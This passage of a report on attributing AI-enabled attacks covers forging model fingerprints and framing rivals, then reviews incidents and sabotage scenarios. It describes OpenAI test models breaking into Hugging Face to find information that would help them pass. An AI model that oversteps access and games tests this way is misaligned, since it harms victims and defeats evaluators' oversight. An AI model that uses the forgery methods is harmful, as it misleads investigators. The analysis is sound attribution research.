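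MET resisted imitation better, although the researchers ran it on only ten answers to a single question to keep its cost close to that of the other tests. With so few answers, it often accepted weak models that nobody had tuned. Tuning raised Qwen's pass rate from 33% to 40%, a difference of two passes in 30 trials. Zhang and colleagues say MET rejected all the imitations when it used 1,000 answers, but they also report a result for one version of Phi-3 that would count as a pass. They consider 1,000 answers per check too expensive for routine use.

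The success rates somewhat overstate how well the tuning would work in practice, because the researchers made six tuned versions of each weak model and reported the best result on each test separately. The version of Phi-3 that passed MET 60% of the time, for example, never passed LLMmap. A company wouldn't know which test a customer was going to use, so the models the researchers built by combining versions tuned for different tests are a better guide. These passed LLMmap 77% to 86% of the time, LLM-idiosyncrasies 51% to 58% and MET 17% to 53%. On MET, the combined Qwen model did worse than the untuned one.

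Some simpler tricks also worked. A company can train a filter to recognise LLMmap's questions and send only those to the real strong model, which passed 35% to 70% of the time. Showing Phi-3 mini five of the strong model's answers before each question got it past LLM-idiosyncrasies 71% of the time, more often than tuning did. A technique from earlier work that disguises a model by blocking its most likely first words passed LLMmap only 5% to 28% of the time, so it is evidently easier to hide a model's own fingerprint than to imitate that of a particular other model.

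### What the tuned models could still do

Tuning hardly affected the weak models' abilities. Their scores on three standard exams moved by at most 2.4 percentage points, and a few rose slightly. The weak models also didn't gain the strong models' abilities, which a customer can test for.

The tuned Gemma solved 9% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 50% for the model it was passed off as, so ten problems would usually be enough to tell the two apart. The tuned Phi-3 solved 78% and the genuine one 86%, so by a rough calculation a customer would need 150 to 200 problems to tell them apart reliably. An ability test shows that the customer isn't getting the advertised model, but not which model is running instead.

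### Framing another developer

The same developer made both models in each of these pairs (Google for Gemma, Alibaba for Qwen and Microsoft for Phi). A successful imitation would therefore cheat the customer, but it wouldn't shift blame from one developer to another. To shift blame, a forger has to imitate a model from a different family.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with four pairings of Gemma and Qwen models. LLMmap accepted 0%, 4%, 6% and 38% of the imitations. LLM-idiosyncrasies accepted 95% to 98% of them, and MET accepted 7% to 47%.

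LLM-idiosyncrasies may have done so badly because its classifier has only two possible answers and was trained on untuned models. Two model families probably differ in many obvious writing habits, and copying those habits is enough to mislead the classifier. In these experiments, a forger could easily have shifted blame to another developer if the investigator relied on LLM-idiosyncrasies, but would mostly have failed if the investigator used LLMmap.

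All the models in the study are small and date from 2024. The researchers name larger models as the next step.

### Why a small correction can be enough

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why tuning with little compute works. They take a weight matrix W in the strong model, its counterpart W′ in the weak one, and the difference R = W − W′. The forger adds a correction of rank r to W′, which can act in at most r independent directions. If the rank of R is higher than r, no such correction can make the two matrices agree on every input.

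The detector, however, doesn't examine every difference. Suppose it sees the output only through a matrix C. With the best possible correction, the largest difference it can see is

σᵣ₊₁(CᵀR)

which is the (r + 1)th largest factor by which the matrix CᵀR stretches its inputs. If the detector looks in no more than r directions, this is zero and the forger can deceive it completely.

Simple test questions help the forger in a similar way. The average squared error after the best correction is at most

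‖R‖² (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …)

where ‖R‖ is the largest stretching factor of R and each λ measures how much the questions vary in one direction, from largest to smallest. If 99% of the variation lies in the first r directions, the sum in brackets contains only the remaining 1%. LLMmap's questions are all about similar things, which would explain why tuning worked so well against it within a family.

The theorems cover a single matrix, while a real model has many, with nonlinear steps between them. The theorems explain why forgery is plausible, but they can't be used to predict how often it would succeed.

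### Evidence of theft that matches innocent models

A dishonest accuser can forge evidence of theft without touching anybody's model. This is framing, because he wants a rival punished and has no attack of his own to hide.

Liu and colleagues describe a dispute between an accuser, a suspect and a judge. The accuser has registered a set of test samples, the answers that his model gives to them, and a sealed, dated record that he can't change later. The judge runs the suspect's model on the samples and calculates

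match rate = samples with the registered answer / all samples

The judge upholds the claim if the match rate is above a threshold T, the accuser's own model passes the same test, and the accuser's record is older than the suspect's.

An honest owner uses samples that only his own model and its copies will answer in the registered way. A dishonest owner can instead use *adversarial examples*, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Models trained on similar data often give the same wrong label to the same altered picture, even if their developers never had any contact.

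The accuser trains a model on data similar to his rivals', alters pictures until his model mislabels them, and registers the pictures with their wrong labels. When a rival later trains a model independently, it tends to mislabel the same pictures, and the accuser claims that the rival stole his model. The dated record supports his claim because he prepared the evidence before the rival's model existed.

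In one scheme, the owner is supposed to search for altered pictures that fool copies of his model but not independent models. A dishonest owner only has to leave out the second condition, and the judge's checks don't reveal the omission.

The judge can't easily solve this by choosing a better threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent models match an honest owner's samples 10% of the time on average, and copies match them 80% of the time. A threshold halfway between these rates would be 45%, and Liu and colleagues consider this kind of compromise the most sensible choice. But a dishonest accuser would still win if independent models matched his pictures 60% of the time. Raising the threshold to 75% would stop him, but it would also let thieves escape by altering their copies enough to lower the match rate a little.

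Liu and colleagues tested five well-known schemes against classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image datasets, and against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. They report that their false claims succeeded against every scheme and model in realistic configurations. They also argue that preventing such claims is as hard as preventing adversarial examples that work on many models.

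The accuser needs data similar to the suspect's training data. The experiments used image classifiers rather than language models. The judge in these schemes looks only at the models' answers. The suspect's training records would be further evidence, which the accuser couldn't prepare in advance.

### Agreeing on the pattern beforehand

Some later methods compare two models' outputs without looking specifically for shared mistakes. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, attacked three of these methods by doing the opposite of Liu and colleagues. They altered pictures to make them unusually easy, so that any competent classifier would label them correctly with high confidence. Independent models then gave nearly the same output, so they looked like copies of one another.

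The attack worked best on a method called ModelDiff. For models that recognise dog breeds, the distance between the accuser's model and an independent one fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for genuine copies. With a second method, Zest, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the copies' average of 0.095. The third method, SAC, could hardly distinguish the dog-breed models even before the attack.

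Shao and colleagues conclude that all three methods are vulnerable. The evidence is weaker for Zest, but a judge would have to set the cut-off somewhat above the copies' average to avoid missing many copies, and might then accept some false claims.

They blame the weakness on methods that accept any similarity between two models. In their defence, FIT-Print, the owner chooses a pattern, such as a 16 × 16 pixel picture of a file and a pen. In one version, he then prepares 256 pairs of test images, one for each pixel, with each pair made up of an original and a slightly altered copy. If a model's outputs for the two images are similar enough, the pixel gets one colour, and otherwise it gets the other. The owner adjusts the alterations until his model's outputs reproduce the pattern, then registers the model, the images and the pattern.

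To check a suspect, the judge runs the images through the suspect's model and counts the wrong pixels. In the main experiments, the judge accepts a claim if at most 80 of the 256 are wrong. If every pixel were a coin toss, the probability of a false match would be

[C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 80)] / 2²⁵⁶

where C(256, d) is the number of ways to get exactly d pixels wrong. This is less than one in a billion. But an accuser who chooses the images carefully isn't tossing coins.

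Shao and colleagues also tested a deliberate false claim. Their accuser adjusted the images so that his own model and several independent models would all reproduce his pattern. This made almost no difference to other independent models, which still got too many pixels wrong to match. Making independent models produce a particular pattern seems much harder than making them give similar answers.

FIT-Print also recognised all 48 copies in the main experiment, including some that had learned a new task, and made no false matches in 144 comparisons with unrelated models. The five older methods that use only a model's outputs falsely matched 4% to 40% of the unrelated models, even though nobody was trying to fool them. A method that examines the inside of the suspect's model did as well as FIT-Print.

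Shao and colleagues have no proof that a stronger attack would fail. Innocent models are also harder to tell from stolen ones when a service reveals only its top answer instead of a score for every possible label. In that case, innocent models get 37% to 40% of the pixels wrong on average, not far above the limit of about 32%. The researchers tried the method on two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT, but only to check that the owner's pattern appeared. The method also needs a trusted institution to register models and patterns with dates, and none exists yet.

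### A signature in the shape of a model's output

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, make the best case that some model fingerprints are hard to forge. The signature they describe follows from the way language models are built, so developers don't have to add it.

Before choosing a token, a language model computes a list of d numbers, where d is often several thousand. Nearly all current models scale this list to a fixed length, which means that it always describes a point on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. The last layer stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

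scores = W(γ ⊙ x + β), with |x| = 1

Here x is the scaled list, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. W, γ and β are weights that stay the same for every output. All of a model's scores therefore lie on one high-dimensional ellipse, which differs from model to model. An investigator can check whether an output came from a particular model by reversing the calculation and seeing whether the resulting x has length 1.

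Finlayson and colleagues tested this check on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss, four models with public weights. The model that produced an output always fitted it better than the others by several orders of magnitude. The check even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from a version saved shortly before its training ended. It needs only a single step of the model's output, whereas a watermark detector needs many words.

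A forger who doesn't have the weights has to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. Five points determine an ellipse in two dimensions, but in d dimensions it takes d(d + 3)/2 points, or about 8.4 million for a model with d = 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of collecting enough outputs at OpenAI's September 2025 rates.

| Model | d | Outputs needed | Estimated price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
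| babbage-002, OpenAI's smallest | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,000 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 4,650 at most | 10.8 million | $150,000 |
| Llama 3 70B, if it cost as much as GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16 million |

The forger then has to compute the ellipse from these points. With the best method known to Finlayson and colleagues, the time grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling d makes the calculation take 64 times as long. They recovered the ellipse of a tiny model with d = 64 quite accurately, but estimate that doing the same for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. They warn that the estimate is rough because it extrapolates from measurements with d no higher than 256.

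### Who can check the signature

The check requires the probabilities that the model assigned to thousands of possible next tokens. Ordinary text contains only the tokens that the model output, so the signature can't identify which model wrote a leaflet, a phishing email or a piece of malware. In late 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that let customers obtain these probabilities, and only for a few models through workarounds.

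The checker also needs to know the ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues compare it to a secret key that two parties share to authenticate messages. Publishing the ellipse would help forgers, as publishing a watermark's key would, and a model with public weights can't keep its ellipse secret. The researchers suggest that the law could require developers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the developer denied that its model produced it, the third party could check the recorded probabilities against the ellipse.

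Finlayson and colleagues don't claim that the signature is impossible to forge or hard to remove. The work needed to forge it grows with a power of d, which is far weaker protection than cryptography gives, and someone may find a way to produce points on the ellipse without computing the ellipse. Changing the outputs or the last layer's weights destroys the signature.

An attacker could also avoid forging the signature by saving genuine outputs from many conversations and reordering them so that their most likely tokens spell out a sentence the model never wrote. Each output would still pass the signature check. The developer could expose this by keeping a database of everything the model has produced, but that may be too expensive. It could also use a program to reconstruct the earlier text from each set of probabilities and see whether that text fits the sentence.

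### From the model to the culprit

A genuine match mostly shows which model somebody used. It usually identifies the developer too, but only indirectly. FIT-Print is meant to recognise a model even after further training, so it can lead investigators to the developer of a published model that a stranger has retrained for an attack. The ellipse has the opposite weakness, because it can distinguish two versions of one model but may not connect a retrained copy to the original.

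None of these marks identifies the person who typed the request. Investigators need account records, payments or server logs for that, as in the cases against the Russian officers. The table also lists watermarks and signed provenance records for comparison.

| Method | Who can check it | What forging it takes | Shows which model? | Shows who made it? | Shows who operated it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
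| Answers to chosen questions (LLMmap) | Anyone who can query the model | Cheap tuning within a family; mostly failed between families | Yes | Through the model | No |
| Statistics of the output (LLM-idiosyncrasies, MET) | Anyone with answers from the suspect and the genuine model | Cheap tuning; much harder against MET with 1,000 answers | Yes | Through the model | No |
| Comparison of weights | Anyone with both sets of weights | Not measured in these studies | Yes, or its ancestor | Through the model | No |
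| Secret responses | A judge with the registered samples | A model trained on similar data and some altered pictures | Whether it is a copy | The original's owner, if honest | No |
| Registered pattern (FIT-Print) | A judge with the registered images and pattern | No success in small tests, but no proof | Whether it is a copy | The original's owner | No |
| Ellipse signature | Anyone with the ellipse and the token probabilities | From $1,000 to millions of dollars, plus perhaps impossible computing; almost nothing if the weights are public | Yes, down to the version | Through the model | No |
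| Text watermark | Anyone with the secret key | As few as 100 pairs of texts for success about half the time | Yes, if each model has its own key | The holder of the key | No |
| Signed provenance record | Anyone, using the public key | A stolen key or a device tricked into signing | Only if the record names it | The signer, who may not be the developer | Not by itself |

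## Suspicion and accusation in AI incidents

The researchers in the fingerprint experiments knew which model was posing as which, but outsiders do not know this after a real incident. Officials, companies and journalists often name a culprit before anyone could test a fingerprint. When hackers sabotaged supermarket refrigerators across Europe in the autumn of 2026, many analysts suspected Russia, France accused Iran, and the US Treasury secretary blamed a Chinese AI model.

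The table separates the model, the operator, the developer and the state for four attacks. No published evidence shows that any of these attacks was a false flag.

| Attack | Model | Operator | Developer of the model | State behind the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French refrigerators, October 2026 | Unknown; a Chinese one, according to the US Treasury secretary | A unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to France | Unknown | Iran, according to France; Iran denies it |
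| The exploit_agent system, made public in November 2026 | Several, some commercial and some run locally | Unknown Russian speakers, according to Google | Several | Google named none |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | OpenAI, which was testing them and did not order the attack | OpenAI | None |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude | A hacking group, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | China, according to Anthropic |

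### Russia as the first suspect

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers changed the defrost settings of refrigerators at about 700 French shops and food businesses. The heat spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros and started at least 15 fires, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026). In early November a second wave hit more than 100 establishments across Europe, and French blood banks had to move some blood to other cold stores.

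Within days of the second wave, many analysts suspected only Russia. Adevărul's *Atac cibernetic asupra frigiderelor supermarketurilor din Europa*, which relays a Politico article, lists Russia, Iran, China and North Korea as the states whose hackers most often target Europe. Experts thought the pattern and the targets ruled out all but Russia. Xavier Bellekens, who runs the security company Lupovis, strongly believed that a Russian state-backed group was responsible.

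Lupovis had put decoys online that imitated refrigeration controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. Obozrevatel's *Температура піднімалася до 50 °C*, citing The Guardian, reports that the decoys recorded 256 attempted attacks from 91 sources between 20 and 30 October. The attackers used "bulletproof" hosting, servers rented from companies that ignore complaints about their customers. Russian groups had used the same servers before, but Bellekens said he couldn't identify a particular group.

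Those dates fall between the two waves, so the recordings cover neither wave. By 20 October the French attack was also well known, and some of the 91 sources may have been imitators.

Rented servers are weak evidence of who carried out an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russian groups use them in 30% of their attacks and everyone else uses them in 20%. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 50% suspicion to 60%. An analyst who was already 80% sure of Russia's guilt would become 86% sure, but most of that confidence would come from the earlier belief.

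Bellekens also argued the attackers needed considerable knowledge of industrial control systems and refrigeration. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that other specialists told Reuters the October attack looked easy. The company behind many of the units said several were obsolete or ran outdated software. If the attack was easy, the hackers didn't need a state's resources, and the list of possible culprits is much longer.

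The Kremlin called the accusations ridiculous, according to TechCentral.ie's *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets*. But two pro-Russian hacker groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed responsibility for the attacks. NoName057(16) published more than 2,500 lines of what it said was login data for Danfoss employees and customers.

Both groups' Telegram channels soon disappeared, so outsiders couldn't check the claims. Cybernews' *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems* quotes a researcher known as CyberKnow, who doubted the claims and thought the groups might have taken credit only after the press suspected them. If so, they drew suspicion toward Russia without the real attacker having to plant evidence.

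Not everyone suspected Russia. James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said it was too early to rule out any suspect, from state agencies to individual hackers. The security company Sekoia pointed out that hackers linked to Iran had a history of similar attacks on supermarkets in Israel and the United States.

The American part of that history may be poorly supported. Food spoiled in shops on US military bases in the summer of 2026, and US officials suspected Iran. But WBJB's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026), an NPR report, notes that the Pentagon hasn't even confirmed that a cyberattack was the cause. An unproven suspicion like this one can easily be treated as part of the suspect's record in the next case.

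### France accuses a Revolutionary Guard unit

On 9 November France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that often calls itself CyberAv3ngers. The accusation appeared in a five-page report by France's cyber, military and intelligence agencies, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). France made it four weeks after the attack, but had taken ten years to publicly blame Russia for the sabotage of TV5Monde.

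The table lists the main clues that French agencies and prosecutors made public, each with an innocent or deceptive explanation. ITPro's *France blames Iran for fridge attacks* is the source for the addresses in Iran that the Paris prosecutor mentioned.

| Clue | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- |
| The attackers' servers had also scouted equipment made by Schneider Electric, a French industrial company | Somebody else used the same servers, or the unit wasn't behind the scouting |
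| The methods matched the unit's earlier attacks | Other groups, such as Z-Pentest, also look for exposed industrial equipment |
| The attackers' systems contained traces of Farsi | Somebody planted them, or the hackers spoke Farsi but didn't belong to the unit |
| Some internet addresses led to devices in Iran | The attackers had hijacked those devices |
| CyberbanNews, a propaganda channel associated with the unit, publicised the attack from 13 October | The channel took credit for somebody else's work |

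The shared servers are probably the strongest of these clues. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026) dates the unit's large-scale scouting of Schneider Electric systems to April, six months before the attack. A forger could have added the Farsi in minutes, but to fake the server connection, they would have needed access to servers the unit had used or would have had to start imitating the unit much earlier.

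Another clue predates the attack. In early October a group called Cyber Isnaad Front, which France considers one of the unit's disguises, released a video about its sabotage of an Israeli food-processing plant that included a taunt in French. Anyone can claim an attack afterwards, but only someone already interested in France would have had a reason to add this taunt. However, the taunt was about protests over education and had nothing to do with refrigerators.

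Reuters couldn't establish exactly how France had reached its conclusion. Since French intelligence services took part, the published clues may be only part of the evidence. Three people told Reuters that Microsoft had privately connected Iran with the attack at least two weeks earlier. This strengthens the French case if Microsoft relied on its own data, but much less if Microsoft and the French agencies shared their data.

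Iran's motive isn't obvious. State-backed Iranian hackers had rarely attacked Europe in this way, and France had largely stayed out of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February. In The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (2026), Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Iran increasingly sees all NATO countries as legitimate targets and wants to spread panic in Europe. Her explanation is plausible, but analysts had found an equally plausible motive for Russia a few weeks earlier.

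Iran's foreign ministry rejected the "baseless and malicious allegations" the next day. According to Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ* (2026), the ministry argued that France wanted to distract people from its policies in the region, that the accusation served American and Israeli interests, and that France was blaming outsiders for badly managed infrastructure. The last point may be partly fair, given the outdated equipment, but none of the arguments addresses the servers or the other clues, and the denial is hardly evidence either way.

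By 25 November France was seeking arrest warrants for three Iranians. Nobody had formally accused anyone of the November attacks in other countries, which the French report doesn't cover. Bellekens could therefore still be right about the November attacks even if France is right about the October one, since another group may have copied it.

Nothing published suggests that Iran tried to make the attack look Russian. If France is right about CyberbanNews, the unit's own channel was advertising the attack within two days, which would be inconsistent with trying to pass it off as Russian.

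### The claim about a Chinese model

On 12 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, claimed that the attacks on French refrigerators had used a Chinese AI model. He said "That was a Chinese model" at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and described the case as "the Iranians using a Chinese model". The quotations come from a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*.

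Bessent didn't name the model. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University in China, objected in the state-run newspaper Global Times that Bessent had given no public technical evidence either. Hu thought Washington was looking for another pretext to hold back Chinese AI.

The objection about evidence is sound, whatever Hu's interests. None of the clues that Techniques de l'Ingénieur lists from the French report concerns an AI model, and the attackers may not have needed one if the attack was as easy as some specialists thought. Bessent spoke of 150 grocery stores in France, but the French figure was about 700 sites, so he may have spoken loosely. American agencies could have evidence that they haven't published, for example from a server the attackers used.

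Even if Bessent is right about the model, its developer may not have known that Iranian hackers were using it. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them privately without the developer knowing. Bessent complained that Chinese models lack "guardrails", which criticizes their developers but doesn't imply that China took part in the attack.

Chinese models were under suspicion before the refrigerators failed. On 8 October Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about the risk of hackers using Chinese AI. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said China opposed both cyberattacks and spreading false information for political purposes. Bessent had his own reason to raise the subject in November, because he was about to discuss AI with Chinese officials.

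After Trump and Xi met, Bessent went further and told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. This is wrong even for 2026, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the GreyVibe hackers used ChatGPT and Gemini. If officials believed it, an attacker could direct suspicion at Chinese developers just by leaving signs of AI use.

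### Russian comments in the attackers' files

On 16 November Google's Threat Intelligence Group described exploit_agent, a system of several AI agents that found and exploited security flaws in software without a person directing each step. Google discovered it on a server exposed to the internet. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

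Google concluded that the operators spoke Russian because their files contained comments and documentation in Russian. *Безпрецедентно*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that one configuration file contained an instruction to enter access keys there and not in a chat. Google's researchers didn't explicitly name a group or a state.

The Romanian outlet Realitatea, in *Google* (2026), notes that the Russian-language comments don't prove that the Russian state directed the attack or that their writers live in Russia. Many people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Israel also speak Russian. The headline of Human Events' *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* (2026) leaves out this distinction. It also calls the AI Russian, although the Russian text Google found was in the operators' files.

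A forger could have planted the comments, but nobody has published evidence that one did. The instruction about access keys had a practical use, unlike the "ugly.gorilla" text in Duqu 2.0, which only pointed to a Chinese officer. The operators also seem to have left the server exposed by accident, whereas a forger would have wanted somebody to find it. Both points suggest the comments are genuine, though neither is strong evidence.

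Fluent Russian in a file is still some evidence of a Russian speaker, but weaker evidence than it used to be. Mistranslations gave away the fake Russian in the Lazarus malware. A language model can now write good Russian comments for someone who doesn't know Russian, so investigators can no longer count on a forger to make such mistakes.

Recognising the attack software may not identify the attacker either, because if many groups run the same system, all their attacks show its patterns. Google saw other hackers using open-source systems such as CAIRN and PentAGI. The FBI warned that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had been using another system, ARTEX, since at least August.

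Google introduced a security product, Google AI Threat Defense, in response to the threats it described, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). Selling this product gave Google a reason to stress how new and dangerous the system was, but not to blame Russian speakers in particular. Google's claim that this was a first was also narrower than in some headlines, because it covered only what its own team had seen.

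### Hugging Face and the attacker nobody had accused

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had accessed some of its internal data and credentials. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", which identifies the kind of tool but not whose it was.

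Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the culprit as an AI agent framework. The public record of those days seems to contain no accusation against a particular company or state.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models, and they were looking for information that would help them pass (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, to detect and respond to the breach. An outsider who heard only that a Chinese model was on Hugging Face's systems might have blamed China.

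OpenAI's admission is strong evidence because the company had an interest in keeping quiet and could check its own records. An outside investigator would mainly have had the traces left at Hugging Face. If OpenAI hadn't recognised its agents, or hadn't said so, investigators might well have suspected a hostile state, since Anthropic had blamed a Chinese group for the best-known earlier case of AI-led hacking.

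The case also shows a weakness in inferring the attacker from the choice of victims, a clue that Rani and colleagues rated as hard to fake. No one at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. The agents chose the target during a test, so a list of Hugging Face's enemies and competitors would have been little help in identifying the source.

People still disagree about who should be held responsible for the attack, though no longer about who carried it out. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejected the allegations and said it had investigated the incident, strengthened its security and published technical and independent reports.

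### Anthropic's evidence against a Chinese group

In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believed this was the first large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

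Anthropic could be confident that Claude was used, because Claude ran on systems the company controlled and it could examine the accounts and requests. Connecting those accounts to the Chinese state is harder. Language, working hours, addresses and choice of victims can help, but these clues have the same weaknesses as in any other cyberattack.

Security researchers outside Anthropic objected that they couldn't check its attribution. By contrast, outsiders could repeat Kaspersky's work on Olympic Destroyer. Anthropic had good reasons to publish less. Its records contain private data about customers and victims, and a full account of how it identified the hackers would help them avoid detection next time. Without those details, though, outsiders have to trust the company's attribution.

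Anthropic's admission that hackers had misused Claude was embarrassing, which makes it more believable. But the admission doesn't lend the same credibility to the claim about China, because being outwitted by a foreign state is less embarrassing than being outwitted by ordinary criminals.

### Accusations of copying

A developer may be accused of copying another model through *distillation*, which means training its own model on that model's answers. In July 2026 Anthropic complained that developers in China were systematically using the output of leading American models without permission to build cheaper competitors. It cut off access for Alibaba and other companies accused of this, according to Lenta.ru's *Американский министр допустил введение санкций против китайских ИИ-компаний* (2026).

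Bessent took up the complaint on 21 July, when he said that the government would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports. The next day he threatened sanctions and export restrictions for "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft" (quoted in Güldoğan, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*, 2026).

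In an interview quoted by The CyberWire, Bessent also said that "we are finding watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones. This is technically possible, since An and colleagues found that a model trained on watermarked text can acquire the watermark.

But Bessent didn't say in the quoted remark which models he meant or who had tested them. He may have used "watermark" loosely, for instance to mean that a Chinese model calls itself Claude or repeats phrases typical of an American model. If he meant real watermarks, normally only someone with the secret keys could check for them, and the developers who hold those keys compete with the companies he was accusing.

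A genuine match also wouldn't show how the text got into the training data. People publish huge amounts of AI-written text, and a developer who collects text from the web will pick up some of it without querying an American model. To show covert copying on an industrial scale, an accuser would need other evidence, such as thousands of accounts that belonged to the same company and asked systematic questions.

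Deliberate framing seems less likely than an honest mistake. The framer would have to get a lot of watermarked text into a rival's training data without the rival noticing. An investigator could check for innocent contamination by running the same detector on models from developers nobody suspects. If European models had the same marks, finding them in Chinese models would be poor evidence of theft.

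In a similar dispute in 2025, which did not involve the US government, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro was derived from Alibaba's Qwen. It based the claim on a statistical resemblance between the two models' weights. Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model.

Both companies had published their weights, so other people could repeat the comparison, whereas they can't check Bessent's watermarks. The resemblance is harder to interpret, because two developers who use similar designs and training methods might end up with similar statistics. The accusers therefore needed to show how closely independently trained models usually match.

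### Accusers with something to gain

An accuser's interests affect how much others should learn from an accusation they can't check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official would blame a Chinese model in 90% of the cases where one was involved and in 45% of the cases where none was. His accusation has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it would raise a suspicion of 30% to only about 46%, even if he sounded certain. If he would blame a Chinese model whether or not one was involved, the suspicion would stay at 30%.

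Interested parties hold nearly all the evidence, so ignoring them would be a mistake. Victims have the damaged machines, developers have the account records, and governments have the intercepted messages. Their evidence is more useful when someone with different interests can examine it. The French case would be more convincing if a company or government with no quarrel with Iran published its own analysis of the servers.

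These incidents can't show how often the first suspicion is wrong. Of the four attacks, only the one on Hugging Face has an undisputed culprit, and the public had no particular suspect in that case. If France is right about the October attack, those who suspected Russia were wrong, but a study would have to confirm France's account independently before counting this as an error. The copying disputes don't have an agreed answer either.

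Which incidents become public also depends on who is able to notice them. Anthropic can see when hackers misuse Claude on its own systems, and Google found exploit_agent because somebody had left a server exposed. If a careful attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computers, the model's developer can't see it. Public cases therefore probably overstate the share of attacks that use commercial American models and understate the share that use open Chinese ones. Bessent could be right that hackers often use Chinese models, but the published cases can't show how often.

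## Scenarios for sabotage, weight releases and AI agreements

There seems to be no documented case in which somebody sabotaged an AI project, released a model's weights or faked a breach of an AI agreement so that another party would take the blame. The scenarios below are weaker evidence than the models, experiments and incidents, because they rest only on arguments about what attackers might want and be able to do.

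### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power will let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that tried would face preventive sabotage, and this threat should deter such attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

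*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an escalation from covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks, then physical attacks and finally broader hostilities that threaten more than AI. Training runs are unpredictable, so covert sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails partly because AI sabotage is harder to attribute. A country under nuclear attack knows who is attacking it, but one whose AI project breaks down may not know who is responsible, especially if advanced AI can imitate another nation's communication patterns, coding style and operational habits. A swarm of autonomous agents might also have no clear operator to punish.

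In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation, so the victim has to know who attacked. Under MAIM, the developer fears losing its project to sabotage, and that loss is the same whoever the saboteur is.

This is a good answer to the question of whether a state will start a dangerous project, but it doesn't cover what that state does after the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to communicate their discomfort through gradually harsher interventions, and they say early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. China can't communicate its discomfort through an attack unless the victim knows the attack came from China. Suppose the United States slows a project in return for a Chinese promise to stop the sabotage, and Russia, which had been behind some of it,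 carries on. Washington would probably conclude that China had broken its promise.

In a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main needs they identified was to establish who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

### Sabotage by a third party

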